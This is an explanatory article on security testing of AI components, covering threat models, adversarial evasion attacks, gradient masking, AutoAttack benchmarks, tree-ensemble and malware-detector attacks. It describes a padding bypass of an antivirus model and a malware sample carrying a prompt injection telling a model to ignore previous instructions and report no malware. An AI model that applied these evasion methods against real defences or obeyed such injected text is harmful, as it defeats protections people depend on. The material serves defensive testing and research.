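# Security testing of AI components: methods, limits and gap analysis

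## What is an AI component, and why is ordinary security testing not enough for it?

Security testing of an AI component means attacking a trained model, its data or its interfaces to find out whether a hostile party could make it misbehave, leak information or fail. Ordinary software has long undergone penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system as an intruder would and report what they find. AI components need penetration testing too, but they also need other kinds of tests, because a model can be easy to fool even when the code around it has none of the flaws a penetration tester looks for.

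An antivirus program might use a neural network to sort files into malicious and harmless. Penetration testers might find nothing wrong with it, since its updates carry valid signatures, malformed files don't crash it, and nobody can get into the management console without a password. Yet someone could still get a well-known piece of malware past the scanner by adding some text from a video game to the end of the file.

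The penetration test in that story is invented, but the bypass is real. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published this way of getting malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network, without rewriting the malware. The product scored files from -1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). SC Media reported that a malicious version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, scored -852 before the bypass and +999 after it. CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), says the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, or 50% by Cylance's own internal count.

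The extra text doesn't break the malware because Windows ignores it when loading the program. Nothing in the file's header or code points to bytes added at the end, so the loader never processes them, according to *secml-malware* (2021), a paper on a toolkit for attacking Windows malware classifiers. The program runs as before, but a classifier that takes the whole file as input also processes the extra text.

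An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) represents a malware classifier as a function f, with f(x) = 1 for a file it labels malicious and f(x) = 0 for one it labels harmless. The attacker starts from a malicious file x with f(x) = 1 and looks for an altered version x_adv with f(x_adv) = 0. The altered file must also still run and do its damage.

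### What counts as an AI component

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard vocabulary for AI, defines an AI component as a "functional element that constructs an AI system", which is too loose to plan a test around. A more useful definition for testing is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from a model or an encoded rule base, together with the data and files it depends on. In the antivirus example, the scanner is the larger system, and the component is the neural network, the file that stores its learned parameters, and the labelled samples it learned from.

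The definition of an AI component should include rule bases, even though they are not trained. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines an AI model as a machine-readable representation of knowledge, a category that includes both learned models and rules taken from human experts.

Several kinds of algorithm fit that description. A rule-based (or symbolic) system applies rules that people wrote down, such as "if a program deletes the backups and then encrypts the documents, block it". A decision tree puts each input through a series of simple questions, which an algorithm chose by looking at labelled examples. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units joined by weighted links, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A language model is a very large neural network that learned from text and produces text piece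 by piece. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. (ISO/IEC uses "agent" more broadly, for any automated entity that senses its environment and acts on it to reach goals.)

The antivirus problem carries over from one kind of AI component to another. Analysts have begun to give suspicious files to language models, and in June 2025 someone uploaded a malware sample containing text that told such a model to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had detected no malware. This is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a language model reads to make it act against its user or operator. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the attempt failed on both OpenAI models its analysts tried. The analysts considered the attempt clumsy and expected better ones to follow.

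### What attackers want, when they strike and what they know

Before testing, a tester writes down a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of the known attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The attacker in the Cylance case wants wrong outputs, which Vassilev and colleagues call integrity violations. In a privacy attack, the attacker wants information. By querying the scanner, someone might work out whether a certain confidential document was in its training data (membership inference), or copy the model's parameters or behaviour (model extraction) and then practise evasion on the copy. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to stop the service. One way is to send inputs that make the model use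 far more time and energy than normal. Another is to reverse the padding trick and alter harmless files until the scanner flags them, which can lead an antivirus to quarantine software the organisation needs, such as its payroll program. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which a user tries to get something the developer has forbidden. An input that achieves this with a language model is called a jailbreak.

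Attackers can target a model during training or after it goes into use. Evasion attacks happen during use. Poisoning is a training-stage attack in which the attacker tampers with training data or a pre-trained model so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later activates it by putting a chosen trigger into an input.

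*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, gives a finer breakdown by lifecycle stage. Integrity is at risk while a developer collects and labels data. The model's confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at risk during training and deployment. ETSI lists no problems specific to machine learning for designing the model or building the software, so a conventional security review can cover those stages without changes.

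Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In white-box testing, the tester has full access to the model's parameters. In black-box testing, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. ETSI calls these "full", "zero" and "partial knowledge". Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and justify white-box attacks as a check against the worst case. A vendor testing its own scanner would be unwise to rely on black-box testing alone, because attackers can learn more about a model with effort. The Skylight researchers, for example, worked out which features the Cylance model relied on, and the CERT Coordination Center expected the same method to work on other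 vendors' products.

### The three parts of a test

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) divides the work into generating test cases, judging the results, and measuring how far the testing has progressed.

A test case for the scanner is a file. The tester might take a known piece of malware and append text from a game, then text from a word processor, then ten times as much of it. The *secml-malware* toolkit automates something close to this. One of its attacks injects content from harmless programs and has a setting that limits how much the file grows. ETSI warns that, for test cases of any kind, somebody has to make sure the system under test does not detect the test inputs and switch to special behaviour that lets it pass.

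Testers need a test oracle, the rule or procedure that decides whether a test result counts as a failure. This decision is easy for padded malware. Everyone agrees that the original file is malicious, and the padding doesn't change what it does, so any verdict other than "malicious" is a failure. ETSI uses "failed test case" to mean one that has found a vulnerability.

The last part is an adequacy criterion, a measure of how thorough testing has been, which the tester uses to decide when to stop. Even if 500 padded files have all been caught, they might all come from the same malware family or carry padding from the same game. A count of test cases therefore shows little about what the tester has left untried, but a better measure is hard to find for a neural network.

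ETSI's catalogue of attack techniques is mostly about altered inputs, and so covers only part of what the attackers described above might do.

### Four differences from ordinary software

ETSI gives four reasons why testers cannot simply carry their old methods across.

The behaviour of a learned model is not written down anywhere. A reviewer who wants to know why a login page rejects a password can find the line of code that does it. Training leaves a neural network's behaviour spread over a mass of numbers, and a reviewer will look in vain for a line that tells the scanner to accept whatever resembles a certain game. (A hand-written rule base is closer to ordinary software in this respect, and even Cylance's model was not purely a product of learning: SC Media traced its bias to programmers who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms.)

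Repairs are harder for the same reason. A programmer can fix a missing password check by adding one. Cylance added controls against tampering, strengthened the model, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, but the CERT Coordination Center still thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The centre inferred this from fields such as face recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether file formats behave the same way.

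Some AI components also change or vary while they run. ETSI has in mind systems that keep learning after release. For example, a spam filter that learns from users' "not spam" clicks might block a phishing email in March but deliver the same email in June, after a campaign of false clicks. The March test result was correct at the time but no longer applies to the filter. Language models vary because they usually choose their words with some randomness, so an attack can fail four times and work on the fifth. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide from the software-security community, therefore tells testers to run their attacks repeatedly and, for agents, to report how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail. Many classifiers neither learn while running nor choose outputs at random. A scanner whose model stays fixed between updates will normally give the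 same file the same score every time.

AI components also raise the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. A tester knows that a login page must reject a wrong password. But if a malware scanner classifies a file as harmless and no analyst has ever examined that file, the tester cannot yet tell whether the scanner has failed. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) treats this as the main challenge in testing such systems. Testers can avoid the problem by padding known malware, since the padded file is still malicious, but this works only for files that analysts have already labelled.

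Finally, the data shapes the component's behaviour, so ETSI wants security testing to cover the data as well as the component. Suppose the antivirus vendor retrains its model every week on samples from a public feed. An attacker who slips mislabelled files into the feed could change next week's scanner without touching the vendor's code or network, and a penetration test of the product would find nothing. ETSI's problem statement also uses the word "poisoned" for data that was merely collected carelessly, with no attacker involved.

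### Attacks, accidents and the system around the model

Developers already test models for accuracy on examples held back from training. OWASP AI Exchange lists this separately from penetration testing and simulated attacks on the model. Accuracy tests cannot replace those attacks. If the scanner misses one malicious file in a thousand, that figure is useful to a hospital worried about malware that arrives by chance, but it means very little against an attacker, who needs only one file that gets through, can try variants in private, and can then send the successful one to everybody.

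Security failures differ from accidental ones more in their cause than in the failure itself. A traffic-sign reader might misread a stop sign because of mud or because of a sticker designed to fool it. ETSI notes that its techniques test robustness as well as security, while Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental errors out of their taxonomy. Security and robustness tests can share methods, but a security test has to assume that someone is choosing the inputs.

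Testing a component is also different from testing the system it sits in. ISO/IEC places tests of the data and the model after unit tests of the code and before integration tests, which check whether the parts work together. ETSI's testing report covers only the component, though it says that integration needs testing too. The component and the system can get different results. An email filter or a conventional signature check may still catch a padded file that fools the neural network, which is why the CERT Coordination Center recommended keeping such layers. Conversely, an agent may resist every malicious prompt in the test while its email tool accepts any command it receives. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to bypass the language model and send forged commands straight to the access controls on such tools, because a restriction that exists only in the model's instructions will not reliably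 hold once an attacker can inject their own.

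## How do testers find inputs that make a classifier fail?

Testers start with an input that the classifier gets right and search for a small change that makes it fail. The Skylight researchers did this by hand, studying one antivirus product until they knew what to append. Research on image classifiers has turned the same search into an optimisation problem that a program can solve, and most standard evasion tests come from that research.

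Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the problem roughly like this:

maximise L(g(z), c), subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε and z ∈ D

Here x is the original input, c is its correct class and z is the altered input. The classifier g gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. The loss L goes up as the classifier moves away from the right answer. The distance d measures how much the input has changed, ε (epsilon) is the largest change the tester allows, and D is the set of valid inputs, for example images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. The search succeeds once some class other than c has the highest score. Testers maximise the loss instead of only checking whether the answer is wrong because the loss changes gradually, so they can tell whether a change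 that hasn't worked yet is bringing the classifier closer to an error.

Without the limit, a tester could replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as a failure. If the change is so small that a person would still see a cat, the tester still knows the correct answer, as with the padded malware.

### Measuring the change

Testers mostly use three distances. L0 is the number of features that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single feature.

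The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same changes very differently. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a tester shifts every number by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, L∞ is only 0.031 but L0 is 3,072. If the tester instead changes only one pixel, from black to white, L∞ is 1, the largest possible value, but L0 is only 3 (one for each colour channel). L2 is almost the same in both cases, at 1.74 and 1.73.

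A small classifier shows how the choice affects a test. It has three features with weights (2, -3, 1), so its score is 2x₁ - 3x₂ + x₃. It labels an input malicious if the score is above zero and harmless if it is below. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) scores 1.0 - 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it malicious.

If the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1, the best plan is to move every feature against the sign of its weight, lowering the first and third and raising the second. That gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), with a score of 0.8 - 0.9 + 0.0 = -0.1, and the label flips to "harmless". Moving all three features by ε this way lowers the score by (2 + 3 + 1) × ε, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.5/6, or about 0.083. The classifier would pass an L∞ test with a limit of 0.08 and fail one with a limit of 0.09.

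Under L2, the smallest change is 0.5/√14, about 0.134, which the attacker achieves by moving each feature in proportion to its weight. Under L0, changing one feature is enough, since raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.167 flips the label. A report that calls a classifier "robust" is incomplete unless it names the distance and the limit.

The sum of the weights also helps explain why such small changes work on images. With 3,072 features and a weight of only 0.1 on each, a shift of 8/255 per feature can move the score by 9.6. Each pixel changes little, but all the changes move the score in the same direction.

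### Following the gradient

In the tiny classifier, the attacker can use the weights to see which way to change each feature. A neural network has no single list of weights on its input features, but it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Training software already computes gradients to adjust a model's parameters. A white-box tester uses the same software to compute the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇L.

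The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, c))

The tester runs the input through the model, computes the loss and its gradient, and keeps only the signs of the gradient. The tester then moves each feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss and resets any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. For the tiny classifier, with the usual logarithmic loss log(1 + e^(-score)), the signs are (-, +, -), so FGSM with ε = 0.1 produces the input (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) from the example.

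That step is the best possible one for a linear classifier, but it may not be for a neural network. The gradient describes the loss only close to x, and the best direction can change as the input moves away from x.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

x_(k+1) = P(x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k, c)))

The step size is η. P is the projection, which brings the input back within the limit if a step takes it outside. For L∞, this means clipping each feature. With η = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, the tiny classifier's score is still 0.02 after two steps. The third step would bring the change to 0.12 per feature, so the projection cuts it back to 0.1, and the score ends at -0.1 as before. Testers often start from a random point inside the limit and repeat the search several times, because one run can get stuck.

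PGD became the most popular white-box attack, but its results depend heavily on the step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so a PGD test with 1,000 iterations is not necessarily stronger than one with 100.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2017, turns the question around. Instead of fixing a limit and looking for any error inside it, the attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In its L2 form, the tester searches for a change δ (delta) that minimises

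‖δ‖² + a · max(z_c - max_(i≠c) z_i, 0)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. In the second, z_c is the score of the correct class, and the term measures how far it exceeds the highest score among the other classes. Once another class scores as high, this term is zero and only the size of the change counts. The constant a balances the two terms. The tester finds a good value by trial, raising it when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds. To keep pixels valid without clipping, the tester writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and then searches over w.

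On the tiny classifier, this search would approach the change (-0.071, +0.107, -0.036), which has the L2 length of 0.134 worked out above. The search gives a distance for each input, which is more informative than a pass or fail at one limit but usually takes longer to get.

### Attacking without the gradient

A black-box tester can't compute the target's gradients, but can train a surrogate model on similar data or on the target's outputs. The tester then runs PGD on the surrogate and sends the resulting inputs to the target. These inputs often transfer, because models that learned similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. If they don't transfer, the tester has learned little, because the surrogate may have been a poor copy.

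Transfer can help even testers who have full access to the model. One defence on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, was built on top of an existing robust model. The defence kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard attacks, but this fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on the underlying model.

If the target returns scores as well as labels, a tester can estimate the gradient by experiment. In the tiny classifier, raising x₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.52. Dividing 0.02 by 0.01 gives the first weight, 2. Two more queries give the other weights. The ZOO ("zeroth-order optimisation") attack does this for neural networks with two queries per feature, one on either side of the current value. A full gradient for a 32-by-32 colour image would take 6,144 queries, so ZOO updates only some features at a time. SPSA, another method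 in ETSI's catalogue, changes all the features at once in a random direction. It needs only two queries per estimate, but the estimates are much noisier.

The boundary attack works even when the target returns only a label. It starts from an input that the target labels differently from the original, perhaps a picture of something else, and moves towards the original in small, partly random steps, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong. The picture gradually comes to look like the original while staying just on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. This can take very many queries, which the operator of a real service might notice or charge for.

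Square Attack needs the classifier's scores but does not estimate a gradient. It picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts the colours there as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the loss goes up. It often needs fewer queries than more elaborate black-box attacks, and it can succeed where attacks with full access to the model fail.

### Defences that only look robust

When a gradient attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the gradient may be useless. Researchers call the latter gradient masking.

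The tiny classifier shows how easily a gradient-based attack can miss an existing weakness. Multiplying all its weights by 1,000 raises the example input's score from 0.5 to 500 but leaves every decision the same, so a change of 0.083 per feature still reaches the boundary. However, the gradient of the logarithmic loss now contains the factor 1/(1 + e^500), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero. It therefore returns the input unchanged, and a careless tester would mistake the failed attack for a perfect defence.

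Croce and Hein found the same thing in a published model. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD barely worked. They divided the model's scores by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change its decisions, and PGD then found far more adversarial examples.

Some defences mask gradients by first passing the input through a step that has no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly. Testers get around this by running the real compression when they compute the classifier's answer and leaving it out when they compute the gradient. Other defences add random noise, which makes the gradient different on every run, so testers average it over several runs.

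An adaptive attack is one built around a particular defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compared adaptive attacks with attacks by someone who did not know about the defence, using images of web-shop pages that AI agents had to read. When the attacker did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but for each defence the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of attack don't overlap.

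More elaborate defences have had the same problem. In diffusion purification, an image-generating model redraws the input to remove any adversarial change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, reports that the apparent robustness of this defence collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Earlier tests had used approximate gradients and too few samples.

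Some results suggest that an attack isn't working properly. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so if Square Attack beats PGD, something is probably wrong with the gradient. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single big step. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture should succeed every time, since it could turn the picture into a different object.

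### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For years, people who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves, with attacks they had set up. A badly chosen step size made the defence look better, and they had little reason to notice. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD). They start with large steps of 2ε and check their progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand the scaling problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

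DLR = -(z_c - max_(i≠c) z_i) / (z_first - z_third)

The ratio divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, as used in the Carlini-Wagner attack, by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both parts by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after all four attacks.

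Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers, excluding defences with random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8. For one defence for classifying handwritten digits, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, and robust accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

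The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under four of the defences. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with an L∞ limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
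| Neural level sets (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Replacement training loss (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples along with their correct labels. All four attacks give fairly similar results against it, as expected if the robustness is real. In the other rows, the results differ more between attacks. Testing the replacement training loss with only the cross-entropy attack would have put its robustness at 89%, when the true figure was zero. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, a defence that switches off all but the strongest units in each layer and so makes the output change abruptly as the input changes. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, did best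 against this defence.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein recommended as a minimum test, not a final one. RobustBench uses it as the standard measure but also records lower robust accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. For the k-winners-take-all defence, 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, would lead the CIFAR-10 table on its AutoAttack result of 75.28%, but an attack that worked around its extra component cut this to 73.10% and put it in second place. RobustBench also restricts entries with random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, since these can defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to improve on Croce and Hein's hand-picked set by using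 a program to assemble combinations from AutoAttack's parts.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255, a gap of 20 points. A model with no defence scored 94.78% and 0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RobustBench's best model scored 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack, a gap of almost 33 points.

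Defences have improved since 2018, when adversarial training managed only 44% on CIFAR-10. But the best model still fails on about one in four of the dataset's very small pictures after changes that most people would hardly notice, and it needed 300 million synthetic training images to get that far. None of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries dates from after 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or only that fewer people are submitting. All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower any of them, and only a mathematical proof can rule that out.

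### Getting AI agents to write the attacks

Working around an unusual defence takes an expert, who has to read the code, find what blocks the gradient and write an attack that avoids it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this.

Their benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Fifty-one come from code that accompanies research papers. To find them, the researchers filtered about 612,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code, then tried to run each one. Most wouldn't run after a few hours' work, often because they depended on outdated software. The other 24 implementations come from a self-study course and implement real defences in short, clean code. They are much like the practice puzzles that security professionals train on.

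An agent gets the defence's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and an L∞ limit on how much each pixel value can change (8/255 for most of the image sets, 0.3 for handwritten digits). It has to return altered versions of all the images within that limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy drops below half of what it was on the original images. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

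General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. It gets the classifier to run on an image, makes the whole calculation differentiable so that a gradient exists, uses FGSM to test whether the gradient is useful, and then extends the attack to PGD. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running and found a gradient for 22. FGSM worked on 13 and the full attack on 11.

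Most of the agent's failures came before the attack itself. In one case it replaced a troublesome step with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which was nonzero but gave no useful direction for the attack. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. When FGSM worked but PGD didn't, the cause was usually gradient masking, which the agent never worked out how to fix. Cost was hardly an obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

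That 11 out of 51 is about 21%. The same agent framework with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has results for newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the exercises but broke more than twice as many of the research defences, so someone choosing an automated tester by its score on exercises could easily pick the wrong one.

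The researchers may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack here does not prove that the original defence is broken. But the models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are far behind those available in December 2026, so 37% is better read as a lower bound. *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026 agents were already inventing attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods against language models.

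### What small-change tests miss

All the scores above concern small changes to the numbers in an image file. An attacker outside the laboratory often has no access to the file but can change the scene in front of the camera as much as they like. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The sticker also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Testers can allow for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, but a trial with a real camera is still worth doing.

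Physical attacks can also target systems that estimate distance rather than classify objects. A pattern of black-and-white stripes can make a self-driving vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The stripes don't have to be faint.

Changes that look harmless can be huge by these measures. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person. But every pixel has switched between black and white, so L0 and L∞ are both at their maximum. ETSI's catalogue includes rotation, translation and other spatial changes, which testers have to run separately because no sensible pixel limit would allow them.

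Semantic changes are noticeable to a person but don't change the correct label. A car is still a car after someone repaints it or it starts to snow. An unrestricted attack may not start from an original image. The attacker can generate a new picture or take an unusual photograph, as long as people agree on what it shows. The tester then has no known starting label and faces the oracle problem again.

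Testers need a different limit for other kinds of input. Appending a megabyte of text to a piece of malware is an enormous change by any of the three distances, but it is trivial for the attacker. A scanner could pass every small-change test in this section and still miss the padded file.

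## How do the tests change from one kind of algorithm to another?

Gradient search suits neural networks that process images, because every pixel is a separate feature and an attacker can set it to almost any value. It is harder to apply to other AI components. A decision tree has no useful gradient, a malicious program may stop working if someone changes the wrong byte, and a program that plays a game faces an opponent who responds to its moves. Testers have to search for different things in each case, and they sometimes get only a list of attacks that didn't work rather than an exact answer.

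### Linear models

Linear models, like the three-feature classifier in the earlier examples, are the easiest to test. The smallest changes worked out there follow from two general formulas:

L∞ distance = |score| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...)

L2 distance = |score| / √(w₁² + w₂² + ...)

Nobody can find a better attack later, because no smaller change exists.

The formulas also show why two models that make the same decisions on ordinary inputs can differ in robustness. Suppose one model has weights (6, 0, 0), another has weights (2, 2, 2), and both give some input a score of 0.6. The L∞ distance is 0.1 for both, but the L2 distance is 0.1 for the first and 0.17 for the second, because an attacker can put the whole change into the one feature that matters to the first model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, saw this effect in linear models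 that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. A training method that concentrates the weight on a few pixels produced a model that was much easier to fool than the model produced by a method that spreads the weight out.

The formulas apply when the attacker can change every feature freely. If a feature is already at its limit, or two features have to change together, the real distance may be larger, and the tester needs an optimiser to find it.

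### Decision trees and tree ensembles

A tree's score changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM would return the input unchanged.

Kantchelian and colleagues explain their alternative with a tree that uses two features, x₀ and x₁. It first checks whether x₀ < 2. If so, it checks whether x₀ < 1 and gives a score of -2 for yes or +1 for no. If x₀ is 2 or more, it checks whether x₁ < 1 and gives -1 for yes or +2 for no. The input (0, 3) scores -2. Raising x₀ to 1 changes the score to +1, and raising it to 2 changes it to +2, so the smallest change that flips the sign is 1.

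A tester can check every leaf of a single tree. Practical systems usually add up the scores of many trees (an ensemble), and a change that helps an attacker in one tree may hurt the attacker in another. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with the desired label is NP-complete for ensembles, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. They therefore use a solver for mixed integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

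Each threshold check becomes a variable p, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each leaf becomes a variable l, equal to 1 if the input ends up there. For the small tree, the solver minimises the squared L2 distance from (0, 3),

4 - 3p₀ - p₁ + 4p₂

under constraints such as these:

p₁ ≤ p₀ (anything below 1 is also below 2)

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 (the input reaches exactly one leaf)

l₁ + l₂ = p₀ (the leaf has to match the first check)

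-2l₁ + l₂ - l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 (the label flips)

The solution is p₀ = 1, p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0, at a cost of 1. A real model needs the same kinds of constraint for every tree. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports that no solution exists, no adversarial example exists.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, against 1.5% for the linear models. But on 100 images that all seven models classified correctly, these two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under every distance measure. This complicates the explanation that small changes fool a model because it adds up many slight, roughly linear effects, since trees are far from linear.

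The researchers then tried to harden the boosted trees by adding adversarial examples to the training data in each of 1,000 rounds. The examples could change up to 28 pixels, so the training targeted L0. The new model became the most robust of all under L0, but it was easier to fool than the original under L1 (the sum of the changes), L2 and L∞. A tester who measured only L0 would have approved a model that was worse on the other three measures. The solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so the researchers reported the best attack it found in an hour. A solver can in principle find an exact answer for any tree ensemble, but it may take too long on the models that most need checking.

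### Fraud detectors and other models that read records

Fraud detectors read records with named fields, such as payment amount, country and account age. A fraudster can easily split one large payment into three but can't make a week-old account five years old, so it makes little sense to treat both changes as equal steps in an L2 distance.

Integer programming can handle this fairly well. The tester fixes the fields that an attacker can't change and sets a penalty for changing each of the others. The tester also adds constraints that keep the record consistent. For example, if a form has one yes-or-no feature per country, the tester can require exactly one of them to be "yes".

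A tester still has to choose the costs and write the constraints. If the tester forgets that a refund can't exceed the original payment, the solver may return an attack that the bank's software would reject. If the tester forbids something that fraudsters can actually do, such as buying an old account, the model will look safer than it is.

### Malware detectors

The solver returns a list of feature values, but an attacker needs a working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) supplied the standard terms for this difference. A feature-space attack changes the classifier's input numbers. A problem-space attack changes the real object, in this case the program, so that it produces suitable numbers. The two are nearly the same for images, but many combinations of malware features may not correspond to any working program.

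In a gradient-driven search, the tester works out which features to change and then looks for code that changes them. In a problem-driven search, the tester edits the program and keeps the edits that help. Either way, an edit usually changes other features too, which the paper calls side-effect features. For example, a tool might copy in a whole block of code just to add one suspicious-looking or harmless-looking web address.

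Appending text to a Windows program leaves it working, but deeper edits can easily break it. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and found that many produced apps that failed to build or crashed. One tool put a web address into a part of memory that couldn't hold text. Earlier evaluations often missed such failures because they checked little more than whether the app could be repackaged, installed or opened. Malware often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even after an edit has disabled the malicious part.

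Some published success rates are therefore too high, because they count apps that no longer do any harm as successful evasions. Five of the ten attacks had public code, but none had a public functionality test, so the published rates are hard to check.

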